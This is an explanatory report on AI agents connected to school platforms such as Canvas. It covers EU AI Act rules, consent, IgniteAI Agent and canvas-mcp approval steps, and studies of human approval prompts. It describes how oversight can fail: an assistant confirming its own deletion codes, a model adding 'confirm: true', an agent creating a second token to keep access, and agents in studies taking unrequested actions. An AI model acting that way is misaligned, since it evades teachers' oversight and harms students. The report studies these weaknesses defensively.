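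- monitoring and detecting prohibited behavior during tests

For the second use, the Commission distinguishes summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a student improve. Only summative assessment would make a system high-risk. This makes the teacher's plans important, because the same comments could help a pupil revise a draft in October and influence her final grade in June. The Commission's examples suggest the following results for different tasks:

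| What the assistant does | How the draft classifies it |
|---|---|
| Comments on practice work that never counts towards a grade | Not high-risk |
| Proposes marks for work that counts towards the final grade | High-risk |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that the teacher uses in setting final grades | High-risk |
| Averages marks that the teacher has already given | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
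| Recommends which level of course a pupil should take | High-risk |
| Watches pupils for cheating during an exam | High-risk |
| Checks submitted homework for plagiarism | Outside the category for monitoring tests |

A system that profiles individual pupils can't use an exemption like the one for averaging marks. A teacher's review doesn't take a marking system out of the high-risk class either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft to mean that human involvement is required for high-risk systems and doesn't affect whether a system is classed as high-risk.

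General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their makers advertise them for almost everything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such an assistant counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding grading in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements promoted it. If the maker had clearly excluded grading everywhere, a school that still used the assistant to grade might have changed the assistant's intended purpose, and could take on the much heavier duties of a provider, the AI Act's term for a system's maker. It is unclear whether one teacher's request could have this effect, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the act divides responsibility.

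According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company presumably couldn't avoid the high-risk class by having one agent read the essays and another enter the marks. But the draft is the Commission's provisional view, and even the final guidelines will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

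Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, a school that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The school must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about pupils, the school must tell them.

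Neither article requires an approval step before every action. A school might comply by letting the assistant enter provisional marks that a trained teacher can inspect and reverse, provided this gives her effective oversight. If a teacher had to click "Approve" 30 times but had no time to read the essays, her approvals would be weak evidence of compliance.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, which presumably includes many systems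 in state schools. Meanwhile, the GDPR applies in full, and since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Can a family refuse?

Schools have good reason to ask parents for consent. Parents may know things that the school doesn't, for instance that the family is hiding from a violent relative and wants as few companies as possible to hold its address. Asking also forces the school to explain what it plans to do. And if many parents refuse, the school learns that it has a problem before it shares any data.

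School is compulsory, and many schools also require pupils to use the learning platform. If pupils have to submit essays there, a parent who objects can either consent anyway or put the child's grade at risk. When the FTC announced the Edmodo case, its consumer protection director, Samuel Levine, said that companies cannot "force students to choose between their privacy and education". Parents are also poorly placed to judge an assistant's security. The PIPC, Vance's organization, argues that moving away from school consent would place a larger burden on parents to evaluate complicated risks.

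Individual consent is also difficult to use when one connection covers a whole class. A Canvas scope that lets the assistant read submissions doesn't exclude pupils whose parents refused. Unless someone adds a filter, a school with a class of 30 needs all 30 families to agree. If each family had a 95 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all 30 agreeing would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. In about four classes out of five, the school would then have to give up the assistant, pressure the families who refused, or ignore their refusal.

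Duties on schools and companies avoid much of this because they protect even a child whose parents never read the form. The Edmodo order is a useful model. It limits data to what an activity reasonably requires, bans advertising and user profiles, and, according to the FTC, allows children's information to be kept for no more than one year. A parent could hardly negotiate any of these terms alone, but a school district could put them in a contract and refuse to connect an assistant whose maker wouldn't accept them.

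Institutions may carry out these duties badly. A small school may have nobody who can examine an AI company's practices, and an official who has already paid for the assistant has a reason to be lenient. Parents can complain to the US Department of Education under FERPA, but a complaint comes after the disclosure, so families still need some way to say no beforehand.

An opt-out can let individuals refuse without requiring the whole class to consent. In the EU, Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object when a school relies on its public task as the basis for processing their data, and the school must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds to continue. FERPA has no equivalent right to opt out of disclosures to school officials, so an American school may have to offer an opt-out voluntarily.

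If a pupil in the class of 12-year-olds opted out, the school would need a filter to keep that pupil's records from the assistant, and the teacher would have to write that pupil's comments herself. The opt-out would also have to be as easy to use as the form that announces the assistant. Two or three such pupils would add a modest amount of work. If half the class opted out, the assistant would save the teacher much less time, and the school would have good reason to reconsider using it.

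## How do agents built into the platform leave decisions to teachers?

When the maker of a school's learning platform also supplies the agent, the school already has a contract with the company that holds its pupils' records. The school still has to decide who may use the agent, and each teacher has to decide which of the agent's proposals to accept. In Canvas, Instructure splits these decisions between an account setting, a permission for each role and an Approve button.

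### Who can switch it on

Instructure released IgniteAI Agent to administrators in January 2026 so that they could set a policy and configure access before teachers got it. According to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-01-17* (2026), the account-level option and the permission to use the agent were both off by default. In March, the company turned the permission on by default for administrators so that they could start "without waiting for manual setup or access approvals" (Instructure, 2026). The account option stayed off, so a university that does nothing still has no agent. Once one administrator turns the option on, the others presumably get the agent too unless someone removes their permission.

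Teachers got access in March. According to Instructure, a university can grant access to any role based on Canvas's administrator, teacher or designer roles, but not to students.

Instructure gives conflicting accounts of whether a university can try the agent in a single department. In a press release, Instructure (2026) promised control at the institutional, departmental or course level. Its chief architect, Zach Pendleton, told customers at a demonstration that the settings can be applied to subaccounts, which universities often use for departments, and to individual courses. But the release notes for administrators and for teachers both say that the agent can't be configured by subaccount. A university might get around this by creating a separate teacher role for the pilot department and giving the permission only to that role.

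The permission is all or nothing. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent*, an entry in its developer documentation, describes the administrators' version of the permission as access to the agent, and the release notes list no setting to let the agent edit pages but not message students. To stop the agent from sending messages, a university would apparently have to stop the teacher from sending them too. Instructure said at the demonstration that it planned some way for the agent to take account of an institution's policies.

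Universities differ on whether to make the agent available. In June 2026, Boise State University's *Canvas AI Features (Ignite AI)* (2026) listed it as unavailable to both teachers and administrators. Ithaca College's *Canvas' IgniteAI Features and Nutrition Facts* lists it as unavailable to instructors. Stevens Institute of Technology keeps it out by staying on Canvas Core, the basic tier, which doesn't include it, but Xavier University has given it to its faculty.

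### What the agent can reach

Whose account the agent is working in matters more than its 500 or so API endpoints. Instructure said at the demonstration that the agent starts with the course the user has open but can look at every course the user has access to, including old ones. A teacher might have access to eight courses and an administrator to thousands. Instructure's January release notes describe administrators using the agent to perform bulk actions and manage configurations across the whole system.

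In the demonstration, a calculus teacher who works for Instructure asked which students had scored under 70 percent on an assignment. The agent found them, created an easier version of the assignment with more guidance, and assigned it only to those students. It then drafted a message telling them they could improve their grades. For this task, the agent needed access to read scores, create coursework, assign it to particular students and write to them in the teacher's name.

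Early in 2026, Instructure described several limits on the agent as intentional. The agent acts only within the user's permissions. The user reviews and approves all content and changes before students see them. The agent doesn't grade student work or modify grades in the Gradebook, Canvas's record of students' scores.

Canvas's usual permission check can't enforce the Gradebook limit, because teachers are allowed to change grades. Instructure doesn't explain whether the agent lacks the necessary endpoints or has an instruction not to use them. If the limit is only an instruction, it has the weakness that South and colleagues found in prompts generally. Instructure's marketing piece *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent* adds to the confusion by claiming that the agent "can do anything you can do in Canvas".

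Even under a strict ban on editing scores, the agent could still affect grades, because it can create and manage assignments, including how many points they are worth. Suppose a student has 9 out of 10 on a quiz and the agent changes the quiz to 20 points. If Canvas leaves her score at 9, her result falls from 90 percent to 45 percent even though no one edited the score. Instructure doesn't say whether the limit covers changes like this, so teachers should read any proposal involving points on graded work especially carefully.

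### What "review and approve" means on the screen

Suppose a teacher asks the agent to move an essay's due date by a week. The agent described in Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-23* (2026) first shows a draft of the action and where in Canvas it will happen. The teacher can then click Approve or Reject, or copy the text. If the action would overwrite existing content, a warning appears and she has to choose whether to overwrite or cancel. After she approves, the agent shows a summary of what it did.

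Showing the location is useful because the agent can pick a different item from the one the teacher means. In January, Instructure warned that the agent could identify which course a user was in but not which page was open. In the later demonstration, the agent correctly identified the assignment when the presenter said "this assignment". A teacher with two assignments called "Essay" still needs to check that the agent has chosen the right one.

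The release notes don't specify whether the draft shows the old due date beside the new one, or whether a changed date counts as overwritten content and triggers the warning. These details affect how well the teacher can review the change. If she asked for one extra week, a proposed deadline of May 14 looks reasonable on its own, but less so beside the current deadline of April 7.

Instructure's accounts of how often the agent stops also differ. At the demonstration, the presenter said the agent always asks for approval before completing an action. In its marketing, the company says the agent "checks in at key points", which could mean fewer stops. In Instructure's customer story *More Time Teaching, Less Time Tasking with IgniteAI Agent*, Amanda Marbury, who teaches biology at Hinds Community College, noticed that the agent paused for confirmation before making changes to her course. This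 supports the claim that the agent does stop, but Instructure chose the story, and one teacher's experience can't show that the agent pauses every time.

Frequent approval requests can become tiresome. The presenter asked the agent to turn a chapter with 11 sections into a module with an assignment for each section. It created the module, then the assignments, and then moved each assignment into the module, asking for approval at each step. If every step needed its own click, that would be 23 approvals (1 for the module, 11 for creating the assignments and 11 for moving them). The presenter called this "a lot of babysitting" and said Instructure was working on a way to approve the whole plan at once.

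That would save a lot of clicking, but the teacher would have to judge all 11 assignments from the plan. If the plan listed only their titles, she could review it carefully and still approve assignments whose instructions she had never read.

The agent may also make an approved change directly in the live course, with no private copy in which the teacher can test it first. In the demonstration, the agent created the lesson page in the teacher's course as soon as he approved it. New material can stay unpublished and hidden from students, but there is no obvious draft stage after approval for a new deadline on an assignment they can already see. Instructure's *How to Write a Great Prompt for IgniteAI Agent* suggests that users state whether they want a draft or want the result "applied immediately", but it doesn't make clear whether the second choice skips the Approve button.

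St. Petersburg College's *Ignite AI in Action* relays Instructure's advice to divide larger tasks into steps. For instance, a teacher can ask which students haven't submitted an assignment, check the list for wrong names, and only then ask the agent to send those students a reminder.

Language may also affect the quality of the review. *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-30* (Instructure, 2026), which covers the agent's extension to Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, warned that the company had fully tested the agent only in English. The notes name Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 as the underlying model, whereas the demonstration showed Claude Haiku 4.5. When Instructure changes the model, teachers may need to reassess how far to trust the agent's drafts.

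### After the teacher clicks Approve

Instructure warned in early 2026 that teachers might have to refresh the page before the agent's changes appeared. A teacher who still sees the old deadline might assume that the request failed and repeat it, moving the deadline by two weeks in total.

The release notes that introduced the Approve button don't describe a way to undo an approved change, and Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Guide* mentions only that closing the agent stops a running task.

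The documentation also does not specify whether Canvas's institutional logs record the agent separately from the teacher. The clearest record is the conversation, which the teacher can delete. Instructure said at the demonstration that it was keeping conversations for about two years and was still discussing the retention period.

Students can tell even less about the agent's role, because it sends messages from the teacher's account and they see her as the sender. Pendleton said that the agent doesn't label its output as AI-generated because institutions disagree about whether it should. Some institutions add a standard footer to course pages or instruct the agent to add a note. Without either, the agent is impersonating the teacher from the student's perspective, whatever Instructure's systems record, because the student can't tell whether her teacher wrote a message about her low score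 or approved a draft of it.

### Larger jobs and outside partners

Instructure's early limit on large multi-step jobs already had an exception in March. Administrators could post an announcement to several courses with one prompt, according to the company's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-02* (2026).

By July, Instructure was presenting much larger jobs for the agent. ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026), an analyst's report from Instructure's annual conference, describes the agent as able to restructure modules across 50 courses at once. Instructure paid for the analyst's travel but had no say over the report. The report doesn't cover how approval works for a job this large. Approving each course separately would take an administrator at least 50 clicks, while a single approval could let one misunderstanding affect all 50 courses.

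Instructure is also connecting the agent to other companies' tools through MCP. ListEdTech names Microsoft and Wooclap as partners. Wooclap makes interactive questions for lectures, and its *InstructureCon 2026* (2026) says the integration will let teachers create these questions inside Canvas by asking the agent.

These links complicate the company's privacy claims. Pendleton told customers that data sent to the language model stays within the same Amazon cloud that hosts their Canvas data. A partner's tool would presumably have to receive at least part of the teacher's request, and perhaps some course material, so the teacher would need to know what data leaves Canvas as well as what will change inside it. The approval screen Instructure documented in March shows where an action will occur, but the company doesn't mention in its release notes what data goes to a partner.

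### How other assistants compare

Canvas has a separate marking tool, Grading Assistance, which works in SpeedGrader, where teachers mark submissions. According to Boise State, it suggests rubric scores and feedback, which the instructor reviews and finalizes. Boise State has switched it off for all courses.

Blackboard's AI Design Assistant appears to do less than IgniteAI Agent. Seneca Polytechnic's *Introducing Blackboard’s AI Design Assistant* presents it to teachers as a source of suggestions while they design a course. If an assistant only makes suggestions, the teacher approves a suggestion by using it and changes the course herself.

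LearnWise offers a closer comparison, although it is an outside company. In April, LearnWise (2026) announced a test version of its Faculty Assistant for Canvas, Blackboard, Moodle and D2L's Brightspace. It says people must approve every action and the system logs each one. Those are firmer public commitments than Instructure's, but they come from a launch announcement that doesn't show what the log contains.

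| | IgniteAI Agent | Grading Assistance in Canvas | LearnWise Faculty Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns it on | An administrator, who also controls which roles can use it | The institution | Not stated at launch, though access depends on the user's role |
| What it can change | Course content, dates, groups and messages, but not Gradebook scores | It suggests scores and feedback | Course content, accommodations and enrollment, among other things |
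| When it stops for approval | Before each action, according to Instructure's demonstration | Before the instructor finalizes the grade | Before every action, according to LearnWise |
| What record it leaves | A conversation history and a summary of approved actions, with no separate log documented | Unclear | A log of all actions, according to LearnWise |

Independent evidence about any of these approval steps is scarce. University of Colorado Boulder's *Canvas IgniteAI Feature Preview* reports a trial of six IgniteAI features, not including the agent or Grading Assistance, with about 50 users between March and June 2026. Based on limited survey feedback, the university found that none of the six meaningfully changed how faculty experienced Canvas. Users found the rubric generator somewhat useful, but complained that the quiz tool took a lot of effort and produced poor questions. The trial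 suggests that teachers will often have to correct what Instructure's tools draft, so approving drafts quickly is risky.

### Will grading stay outside the agent?

Instructure defends the limit on grading on educational grounds. Pendleton, quoted in AI Productivity's *Canvas Launches IgniteAI Agent for Faculty, Deliberately Blocks AI Grading*, argues that if teachers use AI to avoid giving feedback and talking to students, students will learn to go directly to the AI instead. The company answers critics more generally by saying that educators make the final decisions and remain responsible for them.

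Critics doubt that this will be enough. In the James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026), Zev van Zanten, a student at Duke University, argues that teachers find out what their students understand by writing rubrics and grading. A teacher who hands over this work may have correct-looking grades for everyone but little idea who is struggling. Van Zanten is happy for agents to take over administrative paperwork. He also lists grading among the tasks that professors can delegate to IgniteAI. Instructure's documentation contradicts this for the agent, but the IgniteAI brand also includes Grading Assistance, which makes his claim easier to understand.

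AI Productivity reports that Jason Gulya, a professor at Berkeley College, worries about a "dead classroom" in which computers teach other computers. It also describes how workload could weaken Instructure's limit on automatic grading. If an agent saves teachers time, administrators may give them larger classes, and those teachers will have more reason to want automatic grading. If competitors offer it, Instructure's limit could then look like a missing feature.

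Instructure already sells AI that helps with grading. *What We Shared April 2026 New & Next Showcase* (2026) lists Grading Assistance under Canvas Plus, a paid upgrade, and the agent under the more advanced Canvas Next. Instructure said at its demonstration that the agent would eventually pass tasks to its more specialized tools. If Grading Assistance became one of them, a teacher could ask the agent to mark 60 essays and receive 60 suggested scores. The agent would still not have changed the Gradebook, but the teacher would have handed over most of the work that this limit was supposed to keep with her.

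There is little sign yet that Instructure's customers want fully automatic grading. ListEdTech reports that in Instructure's own survey of 1,125 people, 88 to 94 percent were skeptical of using AI for high-stakes grading or academic decisions. That should make Instructure reluctant to drop the limit soon. But people who are skeptical in a survey can still accept suggested scores when they have many essays to grade before a deadline.

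A university that wants a firmer limit can leave Grading Assistance off, as Boise State has done, and ask Instructure to promise in the contract that the agent won't use it. In the European Union, the AI Act's requirements for systems that propose final marks may also slow the change.

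## What limits an outside assistant connected to a teacher's account?

A university has a contract with Instructure, so it can ask for firmer limits on IgniteAI Agent. It may have no contract with the maker of an assistant that a teacher connects herself, and it may not know that she has connected one. Canvas records any grade change the token allows and can't verify that the teacher approved it, because any approval prompt appears in the assistant.

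Official MCP connections are fairly rare in education. According to *Education beats the market median and runs MCP at less than half* (2026), from the API directory APIs.io, the 936 education providers in its catalog are less than half as likely to offer MCP as providers across the market. Volunteers have built some of the missing connections.

### What canvas-mcp can read and change

One such program is canvas-mcp, a free, open-source MCP server by Vishal Sachdev. According to its documentation, reproduced in Glama's *Canvas MCP Server*, a teacher who uses Claude's desktop application can set it up by opening a downloaded file and entering her Canvas address and a personal token. The server then runs on her computer with the token's permissions. Instructure bans asking other users for tokens, but it is debatable whether the ban covers a program that the teacher runs herself and whose author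 never receives the token.

The version released in November 2026 has up to 128 tools, each of which is an action the assistant can request. In May there were 88, according to PyPI's *Canvas MCP Server*. Many tools only read information, such as submissions or discussion posts. Others create and edit assignments, enter grades, post announcements, message students or delete course material.

Labels mark which tools only read data and which might destroy something. The assistant's maker can use these labels to decide when to ask the teacher for approval, but they don't always match the consequences. Bulk grading is labeled destructive, but creating an announcement isn't, even though the tool publishes it immediately by default and Canvas may notify the whole class. Deleting the announcement doesn't recall those notifications. An assistant that asks for approval only before destructive actions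 could therefore write to 200 students without asking the teacher.

### Server limits and advice to the model

Deletion has the strictest procedure. TypingMind's *Canvas MCP 服务器*, which reproduces some of the project's release notes, lists seven delete tools that need two requests. The first returns a preview and a confirmation code. The second must repeat the same details and include the code, so an assistant can't use a code issued for one page to delete another. Each code works once and expires after five minutes.

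But the server gives the code to the assistant, not to the teacher. If the assistant sent the second request immediately, the server would accept it even though no person had seen the preview. The server also requires a preview before the assistant messages students or edits a rubric. The release notes don't mention a preview for changing a due date.

Bulk grading has weaker protection. The assistant sends a list of students with their grades and any comments, and the server processes five at a time by default. The assistant can have the list checked without submitting anything, but this option is off by default. If the assistant misreads the rubric for 30 lab reports, it can submit all 30 wrong grades in one request. Glama, which also rates tool descriptions, gave this tool's description 3.1 out of 5, partly because it doesn't explain how the tool reports grades that fail to submit.

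The tool's description tells the model to leave out comments unless the instructor explicitly asks for them. It warns that students can see comments, that every request adds another one, and that nobody can unsend them. This is sensible advice, but a model can ignore it.

For jobs with 30 or more items, the documentation recommends an optional tool that runs code on the teacher's computer. Its grading example gives 100 points and the comment "Great work!" to every student who attached a notebook file (a document that combines code and text), without opening the file. This is only a programming example, but a teacher who approved similar code would approve grades for work that neither she nor the model had read.

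| Safeguard in canvas-mcp | What makes it work |
|---|---|
| Two matching requests before a deletion | The server |
| Showing the preview to the teacher between them | The assistant |
| A trial run before bulk grading | The assistant, if it turns the option on |
| No written comments unless the teacher asks | The model, if it follows the advice |
| Codes in place of students' names | The server, if someone turns the setting on |

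Glama lists another volunteer-built Canvas server with a safer default. Its tools that can make changes only show a preview until the assistant repeats the request with `confirm: true`. A confused model can also add `confirm: true`, so the developer goes too far in claiming that an accidental or hallucinated request can't change anything.

The firmest limit in canvas-mcp is to leave a tool out. When people reach the server over a network, it offers only tools that read data, unless its operator lists which tools that write data to allow. The documentation doesn't state the same default for a copy on a teacher's own computer, where the teacher is the operator and can change the settings anyway. This limit is therefore most useful to a university that runs the server itself.

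### What happens to students' names

When a teacher runs canvas-mcp on her own computer, student records can still leave that computer. The server passes what it reads to the assistant, and the assistant's model usually runs on a company's machines.

The server can replace students' names with codes before this happens. Canvas MCP's *Educator Guide* gives the example of "John Smith" becoming "Student_abc123". The server also masks email addresses and filters some personal details from posts and submissions. Each student's code stays the same, so the assistant can follow one student's progress, and the teacher can match codes to names locally. These protections work only if the teacher turns on a setting. Even then, a student's essay about an illness or a home town may identify the student.

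The project has become more careful about what it promises. In May, it advertised "complete FERPA compliance" on PyPI and claimed that all student data was anonymized before it reached AI systems, even though anonymization was already optional. In its November documentation, it claims only that the controls can support an institution's FERPA obligations. In May, the project offered a public server but advised teachers with protected student data to install their own copy. It has since closed the public server because, without an access check, the server would have exposed the tool that runs code.

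### Approved and commercial connectors

Claude for Education, Anthropic's version of Claude for universities, connects to Canvas through LTI. Anthropic's *Set up the Claude LTI in Canvas by Instructure* (2026) requires administrators to install the connector in Canvas and enable it in Claude, so a teacher can't connect it alone. Anthropic recommends placing it in the course menu and on the page for editing assignments. The setup steps include no Canvas API scopes, so the connector apparently can't postpone an essay deadline or grade the essays. Engadget's *Claude can now connect to learning apps like Canvas, Panopto and Wiley* covered the three connections together, but only Panopto and Wiley had built MCP servers.

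Anthropic promises in *Advancing Claude for Education* that conversations are private and excluded from AI training by default. It also requires formal approval before an institution can request conversation data. This protects teachers and students from casual monitoring, but makes it harder for a university to check how people use a tool it has approved.

Google's Gemini connector can access more of a course. According to Google's *Set up Gemini LTI™ in Canvas by Instructure*, a Canvas administrator must turn on a separate API developer key before instructors can import course data into Gemini notebooks. Approving an "LTI tool" can therefore involve API access too, so administrators need to check which keys the tool uses.

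A teacher at a university with Claude for Education could still connect Claude's desktop application through canvas-mcp. The university would have approved Claude, but not this much access to Canvas. Wharton warns users that logging in to an AI system with a university account doesn't automatically authorize the system to access university data.

Composio sells connections between AI agents and other software. Its *Canvas MCP server for AI agents and assistants* lists 573 Canvas tools, more than four times as many as canvas-mcp. These tools can grade submissions, permanently delete quizzes, edit users' profiles and create new access tokens. Canvas would still block anything the connected user isn't allowed to do. But if an agent created a second token, deleting the first might not end the agent's access.

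Composio accepts either OAuth, which requires a developer key from the university, or an API key, presumably a personal token that a teacher may be able to get on her own. It advertises limited permissions, central revocation, and logs of what ran, when and for whom, but doesn't list an approval step before each change. If a teacher opened the Composio account herself, the logs and revocation controls would presumably belong to her, and the university might never see them.

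### How universities respond

Wharton would base an assistant's access on the type of data and the contract covering the assistant. An ordinary commercial assistant could access only low-risk data, which excludes student records. An assistant with contractual protections could access more, but generally could read FERPA records only if it kept no copies. No assistant could access the university's highest-risk data. Under these rules, a teacher with a personal Claude subscription couldn't use canvas-mcp to read her students' essays.

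Texas A&M University's *Usage Guidelines, Request Policy, and Review Process* (2025) allows only course staff to request an access token, and only for teaching and managing courses. They must explain its purpose, any specific scopes, what data they will read or write, and how they will store the token and protect sensitive data. They may not keep the data in external storage. Access lasts up to six months and can be renewed. Canvas administrators review each request, and the university's Center for Teaching Excellence explains any refusal.

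Applicants must also attest that they won't connect Canvas to external vendors. Read literally, this rules out using canvas-mcp with a commercial model, because the model's maker receives what the server reads. A teacher could still get a token for her own script that posts one announcement in four courses. Canvas doesn't show the university where data goes after a program reads it, so the university relies on her honesty and the threat of holding her responsible.

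Some of these limits may also be weaker than they look. If the university hasn't enabled scopes for personal tokens, the token isn't technically restricted to the scopes listed on the form. Because teachers' tokens now last at most 90 days, a six-month approval presumably requires a replacement token. Texas A&M University also reviews all current tokens between the long semesters and can revoke any of them at any time.

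The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is more permissive about who may apply, and according to Glama, both students and instructors can request a token through a form. But tokens issued since August 2026 last only 30 days, and the university removes expired ones without notice. An assistant the teacher has forgotten therefore loses access within 30 days, although it could do plenty of damage before then. The canvas-mcp documentation attributes the 30-day limit to Instructure, which doesn't match the 90-day maximum for teachers elsewhere.

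### Should teachers choose their own assistants?

One argument for central approval is that the records a teacher would share are about her students. Another is that she would struggle to judge the software. Wharton considers it unreasonable to expect a typical user, even with training, to work out the right controls across several systems.

Volunteer-built software can also change quickly. By default, the May version of canvas-mcp could delete up to 25 announcements in one request without a preview. Later versions fixed this, but a teacher who installed it in May and never updated it would still have the problem. If the university ran one shared copy, its staff could update it for everyone.

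The case for letting teachers choose is that approved connectors may not do what teachers need. The Claude connector apparently can't move a deadline, and its setup steps don't mention checking course pages for accessibility problems. Canvas-mcp can do both, and neither job requires the assistant to see grades. Letting teachers experiment can also improve the software. After instructors reported bugs, canvas-mcp stopped reporting success when Canvas had done less than the assistant asked.

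Central approval is easiest to justify for student records, because the teacher is risking her students' privacy. The case is weaker for her own course pages. But if one token gives access to both, the university can't easily let her decide for her course pages while requiring approval for student records.

A university could run canvas-mcp itself, allow the accessibility and page-editing tools, leave out grading and messages, and hide students' names. The project provides a design for this on Microsoft's cloud, but every request in that design includes the user's own token. The teacher would still have a token that she could paste into another program, so the university would also need to put scopes on the token.

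### Do token rules push teachers towards browser agents?

A teacher whose token request fails could open a browser agent, log in to Canvas and ask the agent to do the same work. The university would then have no token to delete and no record of its purpose or last use. The teacher would also lose any previews that an MCP server provides.

Wharton takes this risk seriously and recommends giving users an approved way to work with agents, one that meets the needs behind their unapproved use. Its security staff believe that agents are probably already in its systems "with no reliable means of detection", but their judgment doesn't show that token rules drove anyone to browser agents.

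No one seems to have published a measurement of this effect. It is plausible, but some teachers would do the work by hand, and a browser agent might be a poor substitute for a script that updates hundreds of items. Canvas's logs would be little help in measuring the effect.

Universities could survey teachers about their use of browser agents and compare the answers from places with strict token rules and places with permissive ones. They could also ask people whose token requests were refused what they did next. Texas A&M could identify these people because every request there begins with a ticket.

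## Does asking a person to approve each action work?

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a teacher reading a proposed action and approving it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this approval prompt as the main defense against harmful actions in assistants that work through MCP, and often the only one. The evidence on how well people use such prompts is mostly discouraging, although much of it comes from programming.

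### Where the approval can go

Suppose a teacher asks an agent to write comments on 120 lab reports, send them to the students, and give three extra days for the next report to everyone who handed this one in late.

If the agent needs approval for every action, the teacher can check each comment and each new date before it takes effect. But there will be well over 100 prompts, and she may stop reading them. A prompt can also contain too little information for her to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. A command such as "update assignment 48213" doesn't show a teacher what would change.

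A teacher can approve a whole plan with one click. The plan shows that the agent will comment on 120 reports, send the comments and extend 14 deadlines, so she can notice if it has picked the wrong class. But she can't check text that isn't in the plan. The plan approval that Instructure is developing has the same limitation.

If only risky actions need approval, the agent can write drafts freely but must stop before sending them. The person approving gets few prompts, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and the person is never asked about a risky action that the software wrongly treats as safe.

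A standing permission lets a teacher decide once, for example, that the agent may extend deadlines in this course by up to three days. After that, she sees no approval requests unless the agent tries to exceed that limit. The agent could still extend the wrong students' deadlines within that limit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they had been asked to do.

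If a teacher reviews a list of the agent's actions afterward, she can correct a wrong date that she notices the same evening, but she can't undo a comment the student has already read. Review also works only if she reads the list. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did.

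### What people do with repeated prompts

The largest test of repeated prompts comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, a model rather than the user checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

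Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they had no code of their own to lose, but that would not easily explain why the refusal rate fell over a session.

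Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People may engage more when they have something substantial to judge, but rejecting a plan may only mean they want a different one.

Even careful people often approve actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to do so than those who did not (70 percent against 43 percent). A teacher who reads every comment closely might likewise pay little attention to who will receive it.

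Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of a file together, less often approved several of the most dangerous types of action without careful review. This is only a correlation, but it supports showing teachers the old deadline beside the new one before they approve a change.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. These reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely report damage that a prompt prevented.

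Approval can fail even when people see few prompts, so fatigue isn't the only problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or deny each action saw at most 18 prompts, but they still allowed 40 percent of the unrequested actions.

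Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 also let it read private messages that the task didn't require. An unnecessary action can look helpful, so a teacher might also agree when an agent offers to read old discussion posts before it comments on an essay.

Another 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent in the group asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. People in all the groups felt similarly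 in control, so a teacher's sense of control is weak evidence that she actually has it.

### Permissions of different sizes

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tried to reduce the number of prompts by giving people better choices. Applications that use MCP typically offer "Allow once" or "Always allow" for a tool, and "Always allow" covers everything the tool can do. If a user chooses "Always allow" for file searches while working on one project, the agent may later search her entire home folder without asking.

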